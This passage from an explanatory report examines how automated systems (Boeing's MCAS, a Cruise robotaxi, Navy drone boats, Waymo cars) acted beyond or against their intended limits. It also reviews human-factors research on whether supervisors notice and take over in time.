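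The further MCAS could move the stabiliser, the more damage each push could do. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Boeing raised the limit on this movement from 0.6 degrees in the original design to more than 2. KNKT concluded that the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control of the aircraft". In its view, MCAS needed a redundant system and a fail-safe design.

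Certification depends on a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate the consequences of each. The assessment rated the relevant MCAS failure as "Major", two steps below the worst rating, "Catastrophic". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes two weaknesses that KNKT found in the reasoning behind this rating. Boeing had assumed, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also had not examined what would happen if MCAS wrongly activated repeatedly.

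Repetition matters because the pilots may be unable to undo one movement before the next begins. If each activation moves the stabiliser m degrees, and the pilots win back r degrees before the next, then after n activations the stabiliser is out of place by

n × (m − r)

as long as m is larger than r. Say the pilots can recover 1 degree each time, which is again an invented figure. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees they would undo every activation completely. With a limit of 2 degrees, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out after four activations and still moving the wrong way. An analysis of one activation would have missed this, because a crew can correct a single 2-degree movement given a little time.

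The Lion Air pilots also had to work out what was happening. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* quotes KNKT's finding that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about MCAS. AVweb adds that several alerts, repeated MCAS activations and many radio calls from air traffic control distracted the crew.

A different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the stabiliser's trim system, which MCAS needed to move the tail, and landed at their destination. But they did not report the fault, and the aircraft's logs didn't show that they had used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The next crew took over the aircraft with the same bad sensor and were not warned about it.

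KNKT didn't attribute the crash to a single cause. Bellamy (2019) notes that the 89 findings in its 322-page report cover maintenance, pilot training, Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. Albright, who writes for other pilots, worries that the argument over blame may obscure the need for better pilot training. The previous day's flight gives him some support, since its crew stopped MCAS without knowing about it. But that flight is a weak defence of the design, because Boeing's analysis relied on crews responding quickly every time to a program that their manuals left out. The Phnom Penh Post reports that pilots in the Ethiopian crash also struggled to control MCAS, so the difficulty was not limited to one airline's crew.

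After the report came out, Boeing said it had redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, according to World of Aviation. If the two sensors disagree, the program can detect a problem but can't tell which sensor is right, so it has no good basis for moving the tail and should leave it to the pilots. The redesign requires better evidence before MCAS has the authority to act, since a single faulty part could set off the original.

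### A sound routine in the wrong situation

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise later commissioned two investigations and filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's behaviour, in a report that Cruise released with many passages blacked out.

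The pedestrian entered a crossing against the signal, walked across the Cruise robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Nobody was in the robotaxi. Exponent used the robotaxi's data to reconstruct what happened next, counting time from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
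| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.6 metres short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software starts to command braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
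| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

The overreach began at 1.83 seconds. A subsystem in Cruise's cars detected collisions, estimated their severity and selected a response. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. After a side collision, which the software treated as less severe, the car was to move to the outermost lane and stop.

To decide which side of the car had been hit, the subsystem used the position the sensors had recorded for the object just before impact. The pedestrian was lying in front of the car, but its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car, and because of this position error it recorded a side collision. Cruise's software had also lost track of whether the object was a pedestrian,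 but Exponent found that this made no difference here, because the response was the same for anything that was not a motor vehicle.

Even after this mistake, the car might have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a valid place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never identified or tracked them.

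A check on the car's wheels finally stopped it. One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, so the software put the car into a degraded state, a mode for vehicles with a malfunction, and brought it to a halt over the next three seconds. The check was not designed to detect people. Without it, the car might have driven up to 100 feet (30 metres), five times as far as it did, while looking for a place to pull over.

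Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense, because a car stopped in the road can block traffic or be hit by another vehicle. Cruise also had reason to avoid stopping in the road, because its robotaxis had blocked streets and hampered emergency crews in well-publicised incidents. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that the criticism may have influenced the design. The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this name implies more safety than the SAE definition requires, which is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car can meet the definition and still be in a more dangerous place than before.

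Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. On 7 November 2023, Cruise nevertheless filed a recall of 950 vehicles for a software defect. This does not contradict Exponent's finding, because Exponent was looking for parts that had failed to work as designed, whereas the recall concerned the design. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise describes the risk that the collision subsystem may make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise told the regulator that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) repeats that claim without mentioning any independent test of it. By then Cruise had closed its business, and the agency ended its investigation.

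Road testing was unlikely to expose this design flaw. In a chronology that Cruise gave NHTSA, the company estimated that the subsystem could be involved in another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in all. If such events occur independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in d miles is

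P = e^(−λd)

By Cruise's own estimate, such an event occurs once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, the chance of driving five million miles without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. At the lower rate, it is about 95%. So even at the higher rate, a company with this flaw in its software would probably have driven five million miles without seeing it.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could not have prevented the second movement. The car waited 0.05 seconds between stopping and starting again, less than the delay on Waymo's domestic network connections. According to Koopman, the staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was already pulling over. One of them later told a colleague that "you could see and hear the bumps". According to notes quoted by Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff prepared to tell NHTSA at a meeting the next morning that remote staff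 had classed the collision as minor, which made pulling over a permitted response. That classification could not have caused the movement, because the car began moving before the remote staff connected.

Both investigations have limits. Exponent depended on data from Cruise, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors but not the regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. He also disputes how unavoidable the first impact was, and his view is supported by Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided it. There is little to dispute about the second movement. Exponent, which was working for Cruise and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a finding against it, concluded that attentive human drivers would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

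### Where the permission came from, and who could withdraw it

Only the dockside operator made a mistake at the moment of the accident. The test rules prohibited autonomy until the boats were well out to sea, but the operator removed the lock that enforced them. Boeing deliberately gave MCAS its larger range of movement months or years before the crashes, without an analysis that covered what the program could then do. Cruise's designers had authorised a pull-over after a side collision and an emergency stop after a frontal one. The collision subsystem classified the impact, so its mistake allowed a manoeuvre that the designers had meant to rule out.

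Limits that depend on circumstances often have this weakness. The software is allowed to act only when some fact about the world is true, but it can check only a signal that stands in for that fact. For the boat, the fact was its distance from harbour and the signal was the state of a lock. MCAS used one sensor's reading in place of the wing's true angle. In San Francisco, the signal was a laser track of a leg. Each signal was wrong, and each program acted as if it were right.

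Better evidence was available in at least two of the cases. The 737 had a second angle-of-attack sensor that MCAS did not use, and the Cruise car's side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view. A position fix would presumably have placed the drone boat inside the marina. Designers can't cross-check everything, and more checks bring more false alarms, but cross-checks are worth adding to a program that can move a vehicle against its supervisor's wishes. The authority question missing from the Synoptix method would have helped here if an analyst had asked, for each program, what fact its permission depended on and how it would detect that the fact no longer held.

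The chance to intervene also varied. The towboat captain was close enough to see everything but had no control over the drone. Cruise's staff had a connection to their car, but the car moved before they could use it. The Lion Air pilots had a switch and some time, but nobody had told them about MCAS, the program they needed to switch off. Flemisch and colleagues propose that nobody should have more authority than ability. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft, but without knowing about MCAS or the previous flight, they were much less able to use that authority than Boeing's analysis assumed.

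Koopman argues that after a collision, a robotaxi should stay still until remote staff have had a moment to look, even if it blocks the road. Waiting would have caused few problems on 2 October, as the car had already stopped. Inaction would have been safer in the other accidents as well. The drone boat was under tow with its engine in neutral, and the Lion Air jet did not need its nose pushed down. Designers could extend this idea by having a program do nothing when the evidence that it has permission is missing or contradictory. They could not apply the same rule to an emergency brake, because a brake that stays idle whenever its sensors disagree may let the car hit someone.

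## Why do vehicles fail to carry out instructions or respect a closure?

Software that does nothing when it lacks clear permission may fail to carry out a valid order. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that repeats the Wall Street Journal's account. The stalled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. the next day.

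In a routine follow-up report that the Journal saw, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. According to the Journal, four sailors also warned of security violations, safety violations and a potential for loss of life. Such reports rarely contain warnings of this kind, and these cast doubt on the Navy's statement that it had handled the exercise safely.

A rejected command doesn't prove the software was faulty. May Mobility's cars are designed to block commands that have expired or come from the wrong sender, and a drone boat might do the same. A wrong credential, a badly set clock or a required mode that nobody had selected could each make a boat reject valid orders, as could an ordinary bug. If the company's representatives did give the Navy bad guidance, the operators may have been sending commands that the boats correctly rejected.

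### When stopping is the safe response

Designers often make a vehicle stop when it receives a command it can't accept. A stationary vehicle does less damage than a moving one, people can predict where it will be, and its supervisor gets time to find the problem. Designers who do this assume the vehicle will stay where it stopped, nobody else will need the space, and someone can fetch it.

A boat with its engine idling drifts with the current. In a one-knot current it moves about 1.85 kilometres an hour, so a boat that began idling at midnight could be more than 16 kilometres away by 9 a.m. To hold its position, it would need a program with authority to run the thrusters, which creates the same danger as the station-keeping boat tied to the quay.

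On land, a lack of space may be the problem. A Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to drive the car away, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports, using timings from a video, that the officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, as the company's guide for emergency crews instructs. He needed about 30 seconds to get inside and nearly a minute more to disengage the software and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The procedure worked, but it depended on an officer having time to spare at the scene of a shooting.

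Recovery becomes much harder when many vehicles stop at once, and boats that share software and settings can all fail for the same reason. If all 30 boats in a launch rejected commands, five towboats that each needed an hour per boat (invented figures) would take six hours to clear the water. If each boat instead had an independent 1% chance of rejecting commands, the Navy could expect fewer than one stranded boat per launch.

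After many robotaxis stopped in San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some were blocking others. Staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Operators also need to be able to restart a stopped boat, but a boat that rejects commands will reject the command to resume until the original cause is gone. Operators could limit the damage by launching one boat, sending it an order and confirming that it moved before launching the next. If each rejection came with a reason, the crew could correct a setting instead of sending for a towboat.

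### A stop that ended too early

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises Waymo's filing with NHTSA about a collision on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, and the car came to a complete halt at the stop line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the intersection appeared clear, the car drove in despite the officer's order and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

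Waymo filed a recall over this behaviour (26E087) on 19 November 2026, along with another over closed freeway lanes. Each appears to cover all 4,488 of the company's cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The hand-signal fix was already in place by then. Waymo began sending out the new software in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies reports that the paperwork came later partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The fleet kept driving on the old software for at least four months after the crash.

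The car recognised the officer without trouble, as another Waymo had in Los Angeles that January, when it slowed at a green light for a uniformed officer directing traffic, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. (A collision between that car and an SUV caused only property damage.) In the May crash, the car failed to keep following the order after the officer disappeared from view. Waymo had recalled cars in December 2025 for a similar lapse, because some that had stopped for a school bus moved off before its lights stopped flashing, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records.

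### Holding an order until someone releases it

When an officer raises a hand to stop a car, the car's software can either reassess with each new camera view whether anyone is telling the car to stop, or store the order until someone releases the car.

The second design needs only two states, HOLD and FREE, and a rule for moving between them:

- if the software detects a stop signal, the next state is HOLD
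- if it detects a release, the next state is FREE
- if it detects neither, the state stays as it was

Software without memory has no third line, so it is in HOLD while it detects a stop signal and in FREE at all other times. A simplified version of the May crash shows the consequence.

| What the sensors detect | State without memory | State with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Officer raises a hand | HOLD | HOLD |
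| Crossing traffic hides the officer | FREE | HOLD |
| Intersection looks clear, officer still hidden | FREE, so the car enters | HOLD |
| Officer waves the car on | FREE | FREE |

Even without a lorry in the way, the memoryless design would be fragile. Suppose the software checks ten times a second and misses the officer in 1% of checks, independently each time. During a 20-second wait it makes 200 checks, and the chance that it detects her in all of them is

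0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

so in about 87% of such waits it would briefly conclude that the car was free to go. Engineers would notice this quickly, and the usual cure is a short memory that requires, say, one second without a stop signal before the state changes. That removes nearly all the flicker. It does nothing about a lorry that blocks the view for three seconds, because then the misses come in a row. A car with a short memory could therefore pass a great many ordinary tests and still enter the intersection on the day something large drives past.

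TecnoAndroid concludes that Waymo's software did not store the gesture. This is the simplest explanation, but the crash could also have happened if the software stored the order and dropped it after a few seconds, or treated an empty intersection as the end of the order. The car's movements alone don't show which explanation is correct.

A car that stores an officer's order to stop also needs a rule for when that order ends. The officer may wave the car on, or she may walk back to her patrol car without signalling to it once the traffic lights are working. If only a wave releases the car, it could wait at the line indefinitely. Its designers could also let it go when it sees her leave the road and the lights are working normally, or have it ask a remote agent after a set time. But it shouldn't go just because a lorry has hidden her from view. If anything, traffic crossing in front of the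 car suggests that she has given the other road its turn and that the order to stop still applies.

### Closed lanes, April to November

A person giving hand signals can correct the driver on the spot, but a closed freeway lane may have only signs and a row of cones. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such signs and cones in 2026.

Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026),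 and later recalled 3,871 cars.

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride in May in which his robotaxi drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He said it sped up despite the signs and flashing lights.

The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June, but the incursions started again in the autumn.

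| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do so |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area |
| 25 June | Freeway service starts to resume with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

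The autumn figures come from the second November recall, 26E086, as Rivers reports it. Waymo said none of the 11 incidents led to a collision or injury.

On 6 November, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break that San Francisco police were conducting on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars move slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, usually so that crews can deal with something on the road ahead. Rivers writes that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. A planner that treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles would look for a way round them, as it reasonably would with a tractor. According to the recall report, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen with no cones in sight, so the improvement may not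 have applied.

Five days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any California freeway. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working and called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

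The DMV told Kelety that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, but Waymo's filing lists three incidents on 9 November. These could be separate events, with the earlier ones among the first eight incidents in the filing, or one of the dates could be wrong.

### Did the cars break a limit or find a gap in it?

The DMV said the November incidents happened despite a prior restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. If the restriction kept the cars off those roads altogether, the cars broke it, and some part of the system failed to apply a limit it had been given. If the restriction covered only certain closures, such as those on a list of planned works, a car could enter an unlisted closure without breaking any limit in its software.

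Neither CBS News nor Kelety gives the terms of the restriction. Waymo's filing counts the incidents up to 6 November separately from the three on 9 November, which would fit a tightening of the limits between those dates. To classify the last three, an investigator would need the restriction's wording on 9 November, as well as each car's position and the closures stored in its map at the time of its incident.

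The events of the spring make it more likely that the limits had a gap. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* gives "don't drive in mapped construction zones" as an example of what Waymo's mitigations after Phoenix may have involved. Such a rule can't keep a car out of an unmapped zone, and a month later seven cars drove between cones. The Straits Times reports that Waymo, in its account of the November recall, referred to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. This too sounds like a situation the limits didn't cover, though a company might describe a broken limit in much the same words.

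Koopman complains more broadly that Waymo keeps responding to such problems with quick restrictions that fail. Waymo's handling of flooded roads partly supports this. NHTSA recorded an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps, which every affected car had received by 20 April 2026. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Quick restrictions are still better than leaving the cars unchanged while engineers write new software, but they become a problem when a company treats them as sufficient before anyone has checked which cases they leave out.

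### Why cones are harder than a map

The software respects a closure stored in a map by comparing the car's position with a set of coordinates. It can do this before it chooses a route, and the result is the same in fog, at night or behind a lorry. An engineer can test the comparison without driving the car.

A row of cones requires much more of the software. It has to detect the cones, treat them as one line rather than as separate objects, work out which side of the line is closed, and keep treating that side as closed where a cone is missing. Cones 15 metres apart leave gaps about three times as long as a car. At 65 mph a car passes one of these gaps every half second, and nothing physical prevents it from steering through. A human driver knows that the gaps are closed too, but a planner that treats each cone only as an object to avoid will treat the gaps as open road.

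The software must then weigh the closure against everything else on the road. Waymo's June recall report gives two causes, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the zone, and joins them with "and/or". A small model shows how either could send a car through the cones. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that a lane is closed, W the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and H the penalty for staying in the present lane behind some hazard. The car changes lanes if

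W × p < H

If W is 50 and H is 10, both invented values, the car enters whenever p is below 0.2. A planner with sensible priorities will therefore still drive into the zone if the software detects the cones only weakly. If W is 10 instead, the penalty for entering is only 9 when p is 0.9. That is less than H, so the car goes in even though the software puts the probability that the lane is closed at 90%. The June update was meant to raise p through better recognition and W through better priorities.

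Forbidding entry whenever p exceeds some small value would remove the hazard from the comparison. But then one cone fallen off a truck could close a lane to every robotaxi behind it, and a car might not swerve into an empty closed lane even to avoid a pile-up.

Maps can also fail, because somebody has to keep them up to date. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the information existed before the cars arrived. But a crew that starts half an hour early or moves its cones further down the road makes the stored version wrong, and an emergency closure may never reach the map. A traffic break can't be stored as fixed coordinates, because its edge is a line of patrol cars moving down the freeway.

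Several of these incidents came in groups, with five cars on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way. A fleet operator could add the closure to every car's map as soon as one car, or a remote agent watching its cameras, reported it. In May, this might have kept out the six cars that followed the first.

A car can follow the DMV's order to stay off freeways without recognising any cones, because its map shows which roads are freeways and that doesn't change from day to day. Waymo chose the same limit as its temporary remedy for the November recall. The limit has a large drawback, because it also keeps the cars off the many miles of freeway where no one is working.

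### What Waymo's crash record can answer

Waymo told CBS News that the recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and that it still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the two recalls voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Rivers reports that, according to Waymo, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

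If that figure is right, it is a strong reason to let the service continue on city streets. Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive home should care more about the chance of a serious crash than about how reliably the software obeys traffic cones. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and misread police officers. None of the reports on the recalls gives the rate at which humans make these mistakes, or the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly.

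But the 11 autumn incursions caused no crashes, so they would not change the 95% figure, which is based on a crash rate. They are also too few to show that driving through a closure is safe, particularly for people on foot, who are the most exposed. If each incursion carries the same independent probability q of a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 is (1 − q)^11, which stays above 5% for any q up to about 0.24. The absence of crashes is therefore consistent with a collision in almost one incursion out of four.

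The overall figure is also weak evidence about freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on them only in November 2025 and has since suspended the service more than once, so the average may well reflect mostly city driving. A better test of whether its cars respect closures would be the number they entered divided by the number they encountered, with planned works, emergency closures and police traffic breaks counted separately.

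## Can human supervisors tell when to step in?

After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company planned to keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The plan depends on the specialist noticing that the software is about to enter a closed lane and taking over in time. The specialist has working controls and full authority to use them, but people in this position often notice too late or misunderstand what the machine is doing, for reasons psychologists had worked out decades before robotaxis carried passengers.

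### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who ran industrial plants from control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process can add to its operators' problems. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

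Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new target in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below that target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also take over when something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

A supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who must take over within seconds doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

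In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

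Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator often has minutes to respond. A driver has seconds, which makes most of these problems worse. She thought failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. She also noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

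### Mode confusion

Suppose a drone is flying at 100 metres and its operator types "20", meaning it to descend to 20 metres. The autopilot is in a mode that treats the number as a speed, so the drone stays at 100 metres and accelerates to 20 metres per second. In this example of mode confusion, the operator made no typing error and the autopilot has no fault.

It is a common source of what David Woods and Nadine Sarter, in their 1997 work with Charles Billings, called automation surprises. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions with airline pilots. Pilots described asking what the autopilot was doing, why it was doing it and how they had got into a particular mode. The risk of a surprise was greatest when three conditions coincided:

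- the automation acted without an instruction immediately beforehand
- the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked
- the automation gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next

MCAS on the Lion Air jet met at least the first two, because it moved the tail without a command from the pilots and their manuals did not mention it.

Crews generally discovered their mistake from the aircraft's movement and seldom from the displays. For example, they might notice that the plane had flown through the altitude where they expected it to level off. By then, they had less time to correct it. Sarter and Woods explain in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that adding modes makes such mistakes more likely, because the supervisor has to know more about the system and also keep track of which mode is active. Four independent functions with three modes each have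 81 possible combinations of modes.

Most of these misunderstandings did no harm. Woods and Sarter found that pilots developed workarounds, warned each other about awkward features and avoided some modes. This expertise can hide a poor design for years, since the accident record looks good. It also gives designers an easy defence when an accident happens, because the equipment performed as designed and the crew can seem to have behaved erratically. The mode display that the Navy added to its drone boats addresses the weak feedback, but only when someone is looking at it.

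### Takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in all, that measured how quickly drivers can resume control of an automated car. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a simulator, sometimes reading or texting, while software drives. When the software signals her to take over or a hazard appears, researchers time how long she takes to brake, steer or press a button.

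The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers were presumably in no hurry, so a long takeover time doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have responded sooner.

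Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available, compared with short | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with first | −1.00 s |
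| Request by sound or vibration, compared with visual only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

A designer who allowed 2.72 seconds for a takeover would leave many drivers too little time. If takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds (an invented spread) and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would need more than five seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make a similar point about the meta-analysis, noting that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the meta-analysis measured how long drivers took to take over, not how well they then drove, so a driver who took the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next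 lane would still have a fast takeover time.

### A car that began to tailgate

Drivers respond more slowly without a request to take over, and in some failures the software doesn't detect the need for one. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied such a failure in a simulated Level 3 car. At Level 3, the software drives and monitors the road, but the person must take over when asked.

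Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, had each volunteer complete four runs of about five minutes, following another vehicle at 35 to 38 mph. The software at first kept the car more than seven seconds from a collision. Between two and four minutes into the run, the researchers cut this margin to 3.5 seconds, so that the car came too close when the vehicle ahead slowed down. In half the runs, a text warning to brake appeared on the central screen once the margin fell below five seconds; otherwise, drivers had to notice the tailgating themselves. Each person did runs with and without the warning in both light and heavy traffic.

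The UC Davis project summary *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports a collision probability of 6% with warnings and up to 52% without them. The driver had the same controls and authority in every run, and only the information differed. The summary is based on a review draft and doesn't explain which conditions produced the 52%, so it is more certain that warnings reduced collisions than by how much. It also notes that heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warning.

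The failures lowered people's confidence in the software. Of the 72 volunteers, 50 provided usable sessions. Among these 50, 74% agreed before the test that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and 28% agreed afterwards. Perceived trust after each run averaged 4.66 out of 7 with warnings and 3.90 without.

The warning was also unusually reliable because the researchers had created the fault themselves and could trigger the message at exactly five seconds. On the road, the program that misjudges the gap may also decide whether to warn the driver, in which case the warning fails too.

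### An alert that discouraged people from acting

Remote supervisors can also intervene when they shouldn't. In Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), 24 people each monitored groups of three, five, seven and nine automated cars for 15 minutes per group, in an order that varied between participants. Each car appeared as a video with a timer showing how long it had been stationary and a message giving its reason for stopping. The participants had to identify stuck cars and assign them to another operator.

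The border around a video was green while the car was moving and turned amber once the car had been stationary for ten seconds. Bogg and Birrell expected this alert to help people notice stuck cars, so they left it out of one event in each trial. Without it, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. The alert had discouraged needless interventions but also some useful ones.

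Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a pressure to act when something seems unfinished, which the alert relieved by suggesting that the car was aware of its situation. Their other results fit this explanation. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83), and more than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. But without the alert, the screen also gave contradictory signals. Its green border was supposed to mean that the car was moving, while the timer showed that it had stopped. A participant could reasonably have concluded that the system was broken and called for help. The altered event also came at the end of a car's run in every trial, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

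The message mattered more than the colour. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on the messages works well if the car can diagnose its own condition. But the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did not detect that a woman was underneath it, so a monitor who relied on its messages would have had little reason to intervene.

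In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They argue that the field's usual remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can also increase the problems they are meant to reduce. The amber border is a small example. Its designers added it to help people catch stuck cars, but it made people less likely to catch them.

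### What simulators leave out

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same dangerous failure with dozens of people and change one thing at a time, such as a warning. No one could do this on a public road. The results are good evidence about which of two designs works better under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence about how often supervisors will fail in ordinary use.

One reason is that the failures come too often. The UCLA drivers met one in every five-minute run, and in Coventry each simulated car presented a problem that might need intervention about once every ten minutes. A real supervisor may wait weeks for one. Expectation affects the results, because drivers in the takeover studies were a second faster the second time and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Martens and Zhang note as a limit of the research that participants know they are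 in an experiment.

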